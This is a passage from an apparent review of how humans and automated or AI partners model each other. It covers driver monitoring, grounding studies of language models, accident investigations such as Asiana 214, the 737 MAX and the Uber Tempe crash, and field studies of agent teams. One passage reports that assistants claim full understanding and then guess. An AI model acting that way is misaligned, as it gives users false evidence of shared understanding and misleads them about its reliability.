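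The quality of these systems varies widely. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, tested 14 assisted-driving systems, and Quartz reported that none met all the institute's requirements for driver monitoring. For *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), testers from the British magazine What Car? drove six new cars around a 10-mile route, once attentively and once while deliberately looking away. Four cars gave no false alerts on the attentive lap. An MG gave two and a Leapmotor gave three, including one while the driver was looking at the road ahead. In both cars, reading another warning on the instrument panel set off a distraction alert.

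The Leapmotor also gave no warning when the driver looked down into their lap for three seconds. A Lexus repeatedly warned the driver until they raised the seat so the camera could see their eyes. A Kia and a Volvo instead reported that something was covering the camera, so the driver could tell what to fix. One lap in each state is too few to estimate error rates, but it shows that some cars treat a blocked view as driver inattention.

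Drivers' reports of false alerts are harder to interpret. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 American owners for IIHS. When asked what they were doing when the system alerted them even though they weren't distracted, 52% said changing lanes and 37% said adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls. The second group had probably looked away from the road, which fits the system's definition of distraction. The system suppresses distraction alerts while the indicator is on, so some of the first group may have changed lanes without signalling, or looked round before they signalled.

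These drivers misunderstood what the car was measuring, and an accurate alert can seem false to someone who doesn't know what triggers it. Still, 70% of the owners surveyed wanted the system again, and only 4% had turned it off in their profile settings, mainly because it gave too many alerts. But only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and most respondents were men over 60.

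### Adapting to measured workload

A system can also try to detect when a person has too much to do. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested this in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007). People controlled simulated drones while sensors recorded their physiological signals. A neural network classified each person's mental workload as high or low from these signals in real time, and the system made the task easier when it detected high workload.

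People performed better with this help than without it. They also performed better than when the same kind of help came at random times, so the timing mattered. The benefit was larger when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered the help for each person individually instead of using a group average.

The random-help condition makes this a stronger test of a partner model than most experiments on AI partners, which compare a system that models the person with one that does not. But the experiment took place in a laboratory, where the researchers could control the task's difficulty and calibrate the sensors to each person. Someone at an ordinary desk moves around, drinks coffee and worries about things unrelated to her work, all of which affect the signals.

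### Grounding

An AI system can't tell from sensors what a person meant by an ambiguous request. People deal with this through grounding, the process of establishing that they have understood each other. If a user tells an assistant to move her meeting with Sam to Thursday, the assistant could clarify by asking which Sam she means, acknowledge by saying "Thursday, fine", or check whether she wants to keep the same time.

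In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan argued that people in conversation seek enough understanding for their current purpose and try to keep their combined effort low. Saying something rough and repairing it often takes less effort than composing a perfect message. The effort also depends on the medium, since a listener in a spoken conversation can say "uh-huh" without interrupting, but in a text chat the same signal takes a whole message.

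In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Omar Shaikh and colleagues took real conversations, such as those between teachers and students, and had language models write what one of the speakers would say next. The models produced fewer grounding acts than the people had. In the teaching conversations, GPT-3.5 asked for clarification about 85% less often than people did, and rarely at the same points, so asking more often would not have closed the gap by itself. Training on people's preferences between replies reduced grounding further. An evaluator who sees a full answer beside a question may well prefer the answer, even if it rests on a guess.

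GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but a later study of chat logs by Shaikh and other colleagues, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), found a similar gap. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants did. In recorded conversations between customers and human assistants, the ratio was 1.7. Unlike the earlier study, this one found that AI assistants acknowledged what users said more than people do, though they still rarely asked for clarification. An assistant that says "I understand exactly what you need" and then guesses gives the user false evidence of common ground.

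These counts don't show how many questions an assistant should ask. It doesn't need to ask any when a user wants to know the capital of Peru, and chatbots get many more such requests than teachers do.

### A puzzle that requires common ground

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested grounding through a joint task. A Helper sees a pattern of four tiles and explains by text message how to build it to a Worker, who can't see the pattern and has 24 tiles, many of them similar. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on a practice puzzle and four more puzzles that reused the same tiles. Half the people were Helpers and half were Workers. For half of each group, the Helper also received pictures of the Worker's progress.

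Human-AI pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the Helper could see the Worker's progress. This matches earlier experiments with pairs of people, but much of what else was found does not. Human pairs usually talk more to compensate when they lose their shared view. Without a shared view, the human-AI pairs used about as many words as they did with one, and made fewer clarifications and repairs. Their accuracy also did not improve over the four puzzles.

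The message logs show some of the reasons. One person asked whether the tile she had just placed was right. The model answered that it couldn't see her progress and went on to the next tile instead of asking her to describe what she had built. Another person told the model to rotate a tile and had to repeat the correction on the next puzzle because the model placed the tile the old way again.

People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. They shortened their descriptions to phrases such as "the checkerboard", while the model kept repeating full descriptions. Some people also adopted the model's internal tile numbers. The numbers were precise, but people had to remember which number went with which tile or ask the model for a list.

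The study had only ten people for each combination of role and view, so it could easily have missed a modest learning effect. It also included no human pairs, so the comparison depends on earlier studies in which people often spoke aloud. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the results apply to GPT-4.1 and that other models or prompts may give different results.

### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training scores each reply by itself, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage because their benefit comes later. *CollabLLM* (Shirley Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, with another language model playing the user. It then rewards the reply according to how the whole conversation turns out, including how much of the user's time it takes. A clarifying question can therefore earn a high score if it leads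 to a better document in fewer turns.

In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This goes further than the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which tested an assistant only with simulated users. But the training also encouraged other helpful habits, such as making suggestions, so we can't attribute the improvement to questions alone.

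### When a question is worth the interruption

In the kitchen-robot example, a question always took one minute, but how much an interruption disrupts a person depends on what they are doing. Suppose an AI agent is writing a sales report for a manager and doesn't know whether to subtract returned goods. It estimates a 70% chance that she wants them subtracted. Redoing the report would waste 20 minutes of her time, so subtracting them without asking would waste 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average. A question takes her one minute to answer.

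If its partner is between tasks, the agent should ask her. But if she is in the middle of a difficult calculation and would need eight minutes to find her place again, the question would take nine minutes of her time, and guessing is better. The agent could also write the parts of the report that don't depend on returns and ask when she has finished her calculation, which would take only one minute of her time.

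The agent needs to estimate both what its partner wants and how busy she is, and an error in either estimate can lead to the wrong choice. The agent can also make its mistakes quicker to fix. If it writes "returns subtracted" at the top of the report and she can switch the figures in two minutes, guessing takes up an average of 36 seconds of her time, provided that she reads the line.

### Detecting when partners' models have diverged

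Partners don't ask about a misunderstanding they haven't noticed, so some researchers have tried to detect misunderstandings from outside the conversation. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) analysed dialogues from 20 pairs of people who had to identify objects together over four levels of a task. The researchers looked for unsupported beliefs, false beliefs, contradictions and omissions. For example, if one searcher doesn't mention that she has checked a room, that omission may lead her partner to search it again.

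The average number of discrepancies in earlier levels helped predict the number in later ones, though some types of discrepancy were more predictable than others. An AI system could use such a forecast to decide which teams to watch closely. It would still have to find out which fact the partners disagree about before it could step in usefully.

Language models can do part of this more detailed work. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026), models tracked what team members believed in six dialogues and compared those beliefs with the correct ones. The models seemed coherent on straightforward passages but made systematic errors when they had to reason about space or interpret hesitations and false starts. These errors matter for teams that search buildings or move equipment, because their members constantly talk about space and rarely speak in clean sentences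 under pressure.

An AI system can also infer from teammates' actions that their understanding of the task differs. Sangwon Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, used Bayesian inference to estimate each surgical team member's beliefs from their actions. Suppose a team could be following plan A or plan B. If a nurse's actions make it 90% likely that she is following A, and a surgeon's make it 80% likely that he is following B, the chance that their plans differ is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, assuming the two estimates are independent. The system could then prompt them to confirm the plan.

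In simulations based on heart surgery, the method detected over 75% of the cases in which team members' models were misaligned. That figure doesn't show how often it raised false alarms, which matter in an operating theatre as they do in a car. A later system from the same group, *Socratic* (2025), gave advice during the task when it detected a misalignment. In two experiments with pairs of people, it significantly improved performance with few interventions. Both systems watched human teams, so using them in a human-AI team would also require comparing the person's inferred beliefs with the AI's own plan.

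### Letting people correct the AI's model of them

An AI system can check its model of a person by showing it to her. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues describe TalkTuner, a chatbot interface they built for this purpose. They trained small classifiers to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model. The interface displayed the estimates beside the conversation and updated them as the user chatted. If the user changed an estimate, the software adjusted the chat model's internal activity to match.

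With an ordinary chatbot, a user whose messages suggest a low income might get recommendations for cheaper hotels without knowing why. The TalkTuner dashboard would let her see the chatbot's estimate of her income, change it and compare the new answer with the old one. In a study with 19 people, the dashboard helped users notice biased answers and feel more in control. The study did not test whether correcting the estimates made people better at a joint task. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't usually give to users.

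Commercial assistants have used a simpler version. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT that saved notes about users and let them read and delete those notes. In 2025, ChatGPT also began drawing on past conversations, so users who checked their saved notes could no longer assume they had seen everything the system was using about them.

### The privacy cost of being watched

A camera installed for one purpose can serve others. Subaru's driver-monitoring system also recognises registered drivers' faces and adjusts the seat and mirrors for them, although drivers can use the attention monitoring without registering. An employer could use similar data from company vans to discipline drivers. Drivers who expect this may cover the camera, which would also block the information the vehicle needs to help protect them.

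The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires systems that warn drivers about drowsiness or inattention to keep their data inside a closed system, deny third parties access to it and delete it immediately after processing. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not count fatigue as an emotion. An employer could therefore use a camera to detect when a driver is tired, but would probably break the law by measuring office workers' frustration to decide when an assistant should interrupt them.

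Strict deletion makes the AI's model harder to correct. A user can dispute a saved note because she can still read it in the settings. If a driver thinks the car has misjudged her, the chime is her only evidence, because the images that triggered it have already been deleted.

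## Accident investigations in which a partner model was wrong

In the experiments described so far, people who misunderstood an AI system usually lost a few cents or points. Accident investigators study cases in which similar mistakes contributed to deaths. They have evidence that experimenters rarely get, such as flight recorders, vehicle logs and long interviews with survivors, but they can't rerun the event with one thing changed.

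Several of the reports below come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. It names a probable cause and contributing factors, then makes recommendations. The NTSB is not a regulator, as it reminded a Senate committee, so manufacturers and other agencies can reject its recommendations.

Most of the systems in these cases were conventional automation. An autothrottle's partner model does not change as the pilot does. It is a set of assumptions that the designers made years earlier, such as how quickly a pilot will notice a fault. The two cases involving cars come closer to what people now call AI, and the last case involves a chatbot.

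### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The crew had expected the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to maintain a chosen speed, to keep the plane from getting too slow, but it was in a mode that didn't control speed.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) reconstructs the approach. The radio beam that normally guides planes down to that runway was out of service, so the crew were judging their descent by eye, and they were too high. At about 1,600 feet, the pilot flying selected the "flight level change" mode to descend faster. But the crew had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb and the autothrottle added power. The pilot switched off the autopilot and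 pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them.

At 500 feet the plane was close to the right height and speed, so the approach looked normal. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because the engines were still idling and the speed was falling fast. The speed dropped from a target of 137 knots to about 103. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, but the crew didn't try to climb away until the plane was below 100 feet, and by then it couldn't.

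The pilot was a qualified Airbus A320 captain who was still training on the 777. He had 33 hours of experience on the type, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, a trade-press account of the NTSB's public meeting. He told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to control the speed. This was a reasonable expectation for most of the 777's modes, in which the autothrottle will even switch itself on if the plane gets too slow. Hold mode is an exception, which makes sense if a pilot who has pulled back the levers is controlling the speed himself, but the autothrottle could not detect whether he was.

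He could have gotten the information he needed from several sources. The pilots' main displays showed the word "HOLD" at the top as well as the airspeed, and the levers were no longer moving on their own. Only the low-speed alert was hard to miss, and it came too late.

The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's mishandling of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the crew's poor monitoring of the speed. Contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot and Boeing's inadequate description of them. The NTSB's recommendations included clearer manuals, more practice at flying by hand and research into earlier low-speed warnings.

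Investigators and board members differed about how much the design mattered. According to AIN, board member Robert Sumwalt said that other airlines had told him hold mode was not well understood. An investigator replied that Boeing had used the same logic on all its wide-body planes since the early 1980s. Those thirty years of service show that the logic rarely leads to a crash, but not that crews understood it, because they could have avoided crashes just by watching their speed. Three years before the accident, similar behaviour in the Boeing 787 had surprised an American government test pilot, who had far more experience of new aircraft than a trainee does.

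### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Mode confusion, or being wrong about which mode a system is in, is easiest to see when one control has two functions. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The pilots used the same knob to set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. An angle of 3.3 degrees would have brought the plane down at about 800 feet a minute. In vertical speed mode, "33" on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. French investigators could not establish for certain what the crew had done, but thought the pilots had probably entered an angle in vertical speed mode or set the wrong vertical speed for some other reason. Airbus later changed the display so that the two values looked different.

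The psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots get into such situations. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737 through a scenario whose tasks tested their knowledge of its flight management system. Most of the pilots' difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or from gaps in their mental models of how the modes worked together. Pilots often handled routine tasks well but had trouble when an unusual event required them to interrupt the automation or predict its next step.

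Sarter and Woods explained the pattern in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). On a simple device, only the user changes the mode, so a typical mode error is an action that would have been right in another mode. The Strasbourg crew may have made this kind of error. More capable automation can also change modes by itself, when the plane reaches a certain altitude or as a side effect of another command. The operator may then make no mistaken input but fail to step in, because they don't know the mode has changed.

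The Asiana pilot did cause the change to hold mode, but as a side effect of trying to stop an unwanted climb. Sarter and Woods called the result of such changes an automation surprise, in which the system does something the operator didn't expect or doesn't do something they were counting on. Failures to act are harder to detect, since a thrust lever that stays still looks the same whether or not the speed is under control.

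More training can help, but Sarter and Woods also blamed weak feedback. The screen shows the name of the current mode in a short word, and the pilot has to remember what it implies. A display that read "speed not controlled" would require less knowledge. Sarter and Woods deliberately included difficult moments in their simulator scenario, so the study shows where pilots' understanding can fail but not how often it fails on an ordinary flight.

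### The Boeing 737 MAX

A pilot had the wrong model of a machine in the Asiana crash, but in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes the designers also had the wrong model of the pilots. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’* records that all 346 people on the two planes died.

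The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, that pushed the nose down in those conditions by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Indonesia's transport safety committee describes the Lion Air flight in its 2019 final report. A replacement sensor was reading 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it with a switch on his control column, but after five seconds MCAS started again, and this happened more than 20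 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset MCAS, and the plane dived into the sea.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In that time, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees. If the pilots did not respond, it would move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

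The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) identifies a flaw in how Boeing checked its assumption about pilots' responses. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it, so the test pilots had only the movement to diagnose. The Lion Air crew also faced a shaking control column and several alerts, all caused by the same faulty sensor reading. The NTSB's chairman said that neither the Lion Air crew nor the Ethiopian Airlines crew had responded as Boeing and American regulators expected, and added that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

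The pilots' model of the plane was incomplete too. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed. They could see and hear a wheel turning beside them as the stabiliser moved, but the wheel also turns in normal flight. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed might have pointed them to the cause. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on planes with an optional gauge, which this plane lacked.

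The same plane had developed the same fault the day before. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. Pilots could therefore counter the fault, as Boeing had assumed, but not as quickly or reliably as its safety assessment required. The first crew's notes for the maintenance staff left out important details, including the shaking control column, so the next crew learned little from that flight.

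After the Lion Air crash, Boeing corrected part of the pilots' model of the automation by reminding them how to switch off the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed.

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. The version that American regulators cleared to fly in November 2020 compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once for each event and limits its strength so that a pilot can overcome it by pulling back on the column. Pilots also have to practise the failure in a simulator. The NTSB's recommendations included similar reassessments for most other passenger planes and better methods of testing assumptions about how pilots will handle dangerous failures (Philadelphia Inquirer,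 2019).

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, includes the car's log of what its software detected.

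| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The software detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It predicts that a bicycle is moving into the car's path, and starts a one-second delay before acting |
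| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

The car was about 110 metres away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. If it had taken one second to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in less than 50 metres. But the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly failed to detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

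The software's model of the operator was a fixed assumption that she was watching. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for things that weren't there. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the car didn't alert her when the delay began, so the arrangement worked only if she had already seen the danger.

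She was instead looking down while her phone streamed a television programme, and she looked back at the road about a second before the crash. Investigators can't tell from this exactly what she believed about the car, though repeated trips without trouble would have given her little reason to expect it to fail. In its probable cause, the NTSB cited her distraction, along with Uber's poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

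Other safeguards might have compensated for both mistakes. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations after the crash, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. A camera filmed the operator, but nobody watched the video as she drove. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, removed the delay and kept the factory braking on. It also changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

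### Ford's hands-free system

Unlike the Uber car, which was a prototype with a paid operator, Ford's BlueCruise is on sale to the public. It steers and controls speed on motorways while the driver watches the road and a camera monitors the driver. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes that killed three people within nine days in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night, with no recorded braking or steering by the driver or the car.

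In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 miles an hour when the car ahead swerved to avoid a stopped Honda. The Ford's driver was busy with the infotainment screen and did not respond. The NTSB concluded that the driver had relied too much on the automation. It also found that the Ford's collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at motorway speed at night. The systems were therefore likely to fail in a situation where an inattentive driver most needed them.

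Ford's model of the driver failed too. The camera system ran a timer whenever the driver looked away from the road, but a brief glance back reset it. Suppose the timer triggers an alert after five seconds, and a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 2.5 seconds and at the road for half a second. She would spend 83% of the time looking at the screen and never get an alert. At the Ford's speed, she would travel more than 80 metres during each look at the screen. A monitor that used Euro NCAP's standard, a total of 10 seconds looking away within 30 seconds, would flag her after 11.5 seconds.

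In the Philadelphia crash, the system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held up in the driver's line of sight, so the driver could have used her phone without triggering an alert. The NTSB thought she was likely using it. If so, the camera would have given the car false evidence that she was watching the road.

A wrong partner model explains less of the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB's probable cause also includes impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis. The driver was travelling at about 72 miles an hour through roadworks with a limit of 45. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so she would have needed about 2.6 times as much of it as at the limit. An impaired driver in an ordinary car might have had the same crash. The automation still played a part, because Ford let drivers use it at that speed, which the NTSB counted as a contributing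 factor.

The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while they used BlueCruise. In its March 2026 report, it asked Ford to improve how the system monitors drivers' attention and limits speed, and asked the federal government for performance standards and better crash records. The NTSB (2026) sent these non-binding recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation on 14 April. A separate federal standard, issued before the report, covers automatic braking in situations like these two crashes.

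### The Patriot missile fratricides

A driver who is unsure about a car can usually brake and lose a few seconds, but soldiers operating an air-defence system may have to decide almost at once, and people may die whichever way they choose. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading for the battery. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The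 crew fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The crew's model of the software was wrong about how it would classify a friendly jet descending towards the battery. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include such a jet, and the crew's training hadn't prepared them to suspect this. Wider air-traffic information might have corrected them, but much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the crew's training made waiting look like the dangerous option.

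On 2 April, Patriot batteries tracked a ballistic missile that didn't exist and fired two interceptors, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander had ordered the launchers readied but had not ordered anyone to fire. The system was in an automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the second shootdown also involved mode confusion.

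In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, the batteries faced only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel recommended more human oversight and control, and better ways to identify friendly aircraft.

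Even rare errors matter a great deal when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. Suppose the software encounters ten missiles and 40,000 friendly flights. If it identifies every missile correctly and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report 14 missiles, of which four, or 29%, would be friendly aircraft. A crew that correctly believed the software rarely makes this mistake could still be wrong to trust it when it reports a missile.

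Human oversight helps only if people have enough time and information to disagree with the system. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued that the Army had automated the system without training crews to supervise it. A crew member who could veto an engagement but had no independent evidence about the target would approve nearly everything.

### A false cargo report

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story from September 2026, describes a case that, unlike the earlier ones, involved a language model. The story relies on unnamed sources, four of them according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), so it is much weaker evidence than an official investigation.

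By this account, an intelligence report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to two of the sources, as reported in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Officials then looked at the report more closely, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation.

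Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays more of CNN's account of how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and produced the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated the report.

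The analyst apparently trusted the chatbot's reading of the manifest. The officers who received the report didn't know that an AI system was involved, so they had no reason to consider whatever they knew about chatbots' mistakes. They seem to have applied their model of human analysts, whose reports normally reach that format after someone has checked the evidence. The second use of AI made this report look as if its evidence had been checked too.

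If the report had noted that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and had linked to the original manifest, its readers would have had a reason and a means to check. A person finally found the error by going back over the evidence shortly before the operation. It isn't clear from this account what prompted the review, so we can't tell whether the military's procedures caught the error or the officers were lucky.

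CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Hindustan Times reports that officials familiar with the military's AI systems say there is no single standard for checking the systems' output.

### What accident reports can and cannot show

A good accident report can prove that a mechanism exists. On Asiana 214, three pilots let an airliner slow down by more than 30 knots because they expected the autothrottle to prevent it. Before the crash, an engineer could have dismissed this as far-fetched. The recorders showed what happened and in what order, and one pilot's interview gave evidence, independent of the crash itself, of what he had believed.

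Investigators often lack evidence of what a person expected a system to do. The San Antonio log, for example, shows where the driver was looking, but not what the driver expected the car to do. If investigators infer overreliance from a failure to brake and then use overreliance to explain that failure, they are using the circular reasoning that critics of situation awareness warned about. The test-track study of drivers who hit obstacles they were watching provides some independent support for that explanation, since the researchers could compare drivers under controlled conditions.

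Crash reports also can't show how often a wrong model leads to a crash. Suppose 80% of drivers in investigated crashes trusted their cars too much. If 80% of drivers on uneventful journeys do too, overtrusting drivers are no more likely to crash than other drivers. If only 20% do, overtrusting drivers are 16 times as likely to crash. The crash reports would be the same in both cases, so investigators would also need data about uneventful journeys to tell which is true.

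The NTSB concluded that federal data on crashes involving partial automation were probably incomplete. It found that Ford's data systems didn't directly transmit signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers could be slow to learn of crashes and differed in how they reported them. A manufacturer that collects more data may therefore appear to have more crashes.

Investigators also know the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about obscure historical events and estimate how likely various outcomes had been. People who had been told the outcome judged it more likely, and thought they would have expected it without being told. Similarly, the word "HOLD" on the Asiana pilots' displays looks like an obvious warning to a reader who knows what it meant, but for the crew it was one small item among many during a landing that was already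 going badly.

Investigators can reduce this bias by reconstructing what the crew could see and hear moment by moment, or by giving the same situation to other pilots who don't know what is coming. They still have to decide which factors to call causes. Ethiopia's investigators and the NTSB had the same flight data from the second 737 MAX crash. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected that the report included too little about how the crew had responded.

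## Field studies, usage records and surveys

Researchers study ordinary work with AI systems by watching teams, counting users' actions in software logs or asking people what they believe. Much of the recent evidence comes from people who use coding agents, which read, edit and run code on a user's instructions.

### Two teams and a repository

In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied two teams, along with their own group at Microsoft Research. They wanted to know how people and agents stay coordinated over weeks of work when most of them aren't working at the same time.

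One of the teams studied was a small scientific group that analysed large biological datasets and rarely met in person. Between March and June 2026, the researchers interviewed four of its members, observed five working sessions and read some of the team's chats with an AI assistant. The team kept its notes, slides, data definitions and earlier work in a shared store that agents could also read. Before an agent wrote any analysis code, it asked the team a series of structured questions, and the answers went into a written specification. Three members each gave a different answer to one question, which exposed a previously hidden disagreement.

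These sessions helped the people who took part, but much of the discussion that led them to agree never reached the specification or the agent. The team also had trouble handing over work. For example, a statistician who received agent-written code from a biologist might see what the code did but not why the team had chosen that approach.

The other was a machine learning research team that planned its work in quarterly objectives, two-week sprints and weekly meetings. Seven of its members gave interviews. Between meetings, people sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective when they had different ideas about priorities or what would count as success. Since nobody openly disagreed, they often didn't notice until the next meeting. Members said agents could widen these differences by producing more code and analysis than any one person understood.

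The researchers' own group kept its goals, specifications, agent instructions and meeting transcripts in a repository called the Assembly. The group's agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but the group often developed its ideas in meetings, and the written goals were sometimes out of date. The agents could also consult the transcripts, but there were 186 of them by the time of writing, and the group found it hard to tell which material an agent was using.

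### Build, act, drift and rebuild

Lindley and colleagues describe this kind of work as a cycle. People and agents build enough shared understanding to start, then act on it. Their interpretations drift apart as the work changes, and they have to rebuild that understanding before they can safely continue. The stages can overlap, and some drift is useful, for example when two specialists explore different explanations of the same result.

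In one case from the Assembly, the group wrote in a file that it wanted to show its technology to an engineering team and explore working together. One agent used the file to help produce a plan for the meeting, and another turned the plan into a presentation. The goal was current when the agents used it but was likely to be out of date soon after the meeting.

Suppose the engineers say at the meeting that they aren't interested in a joint project but would like to test the software. The group agrees to prepare a test version, but nobody edits the goal file. A week later, someone asks an agent to draft a follow-up message. The agent finds the file and writes a draft proposing a joint project. It has followed the right document correctly, but nothing in the file shows that the group has changed its mind.

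Both partner models are wrong in this example. The agent's model of what the group wants is a week old, and the person who asked for the draft assumes the agent has accounted for the meeting. Adding the transcript to the repository might not help, because the agent would also have to find the relevant passage and prioritize it over the goal file.

Lindley and colleagues therefore want systems to help people and agents judge a document's status, such as whether it is current and whether the team still accepts it. This status can differ from person to person. A statistician may still consider a result unverified after a programmer has accepted it. Checking every document before every step would take too long, so they propose checking at "consequential moments". At these moments, an action depends on a document whose status is uncertain, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to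 other people's work. Sending the message to the engineers would qualify, but saving a private draft probably wouldn't.

The researchers say they have not yet tested the framework on new work. Their cases are small, one of them is their own, and they used AI tools to help analyse the interviews. The study shows how a stored plan can outlast the agreement behind it, but it can't show how often this happens or whether checks at consequential moments would prevent it.

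### Context files and feedback

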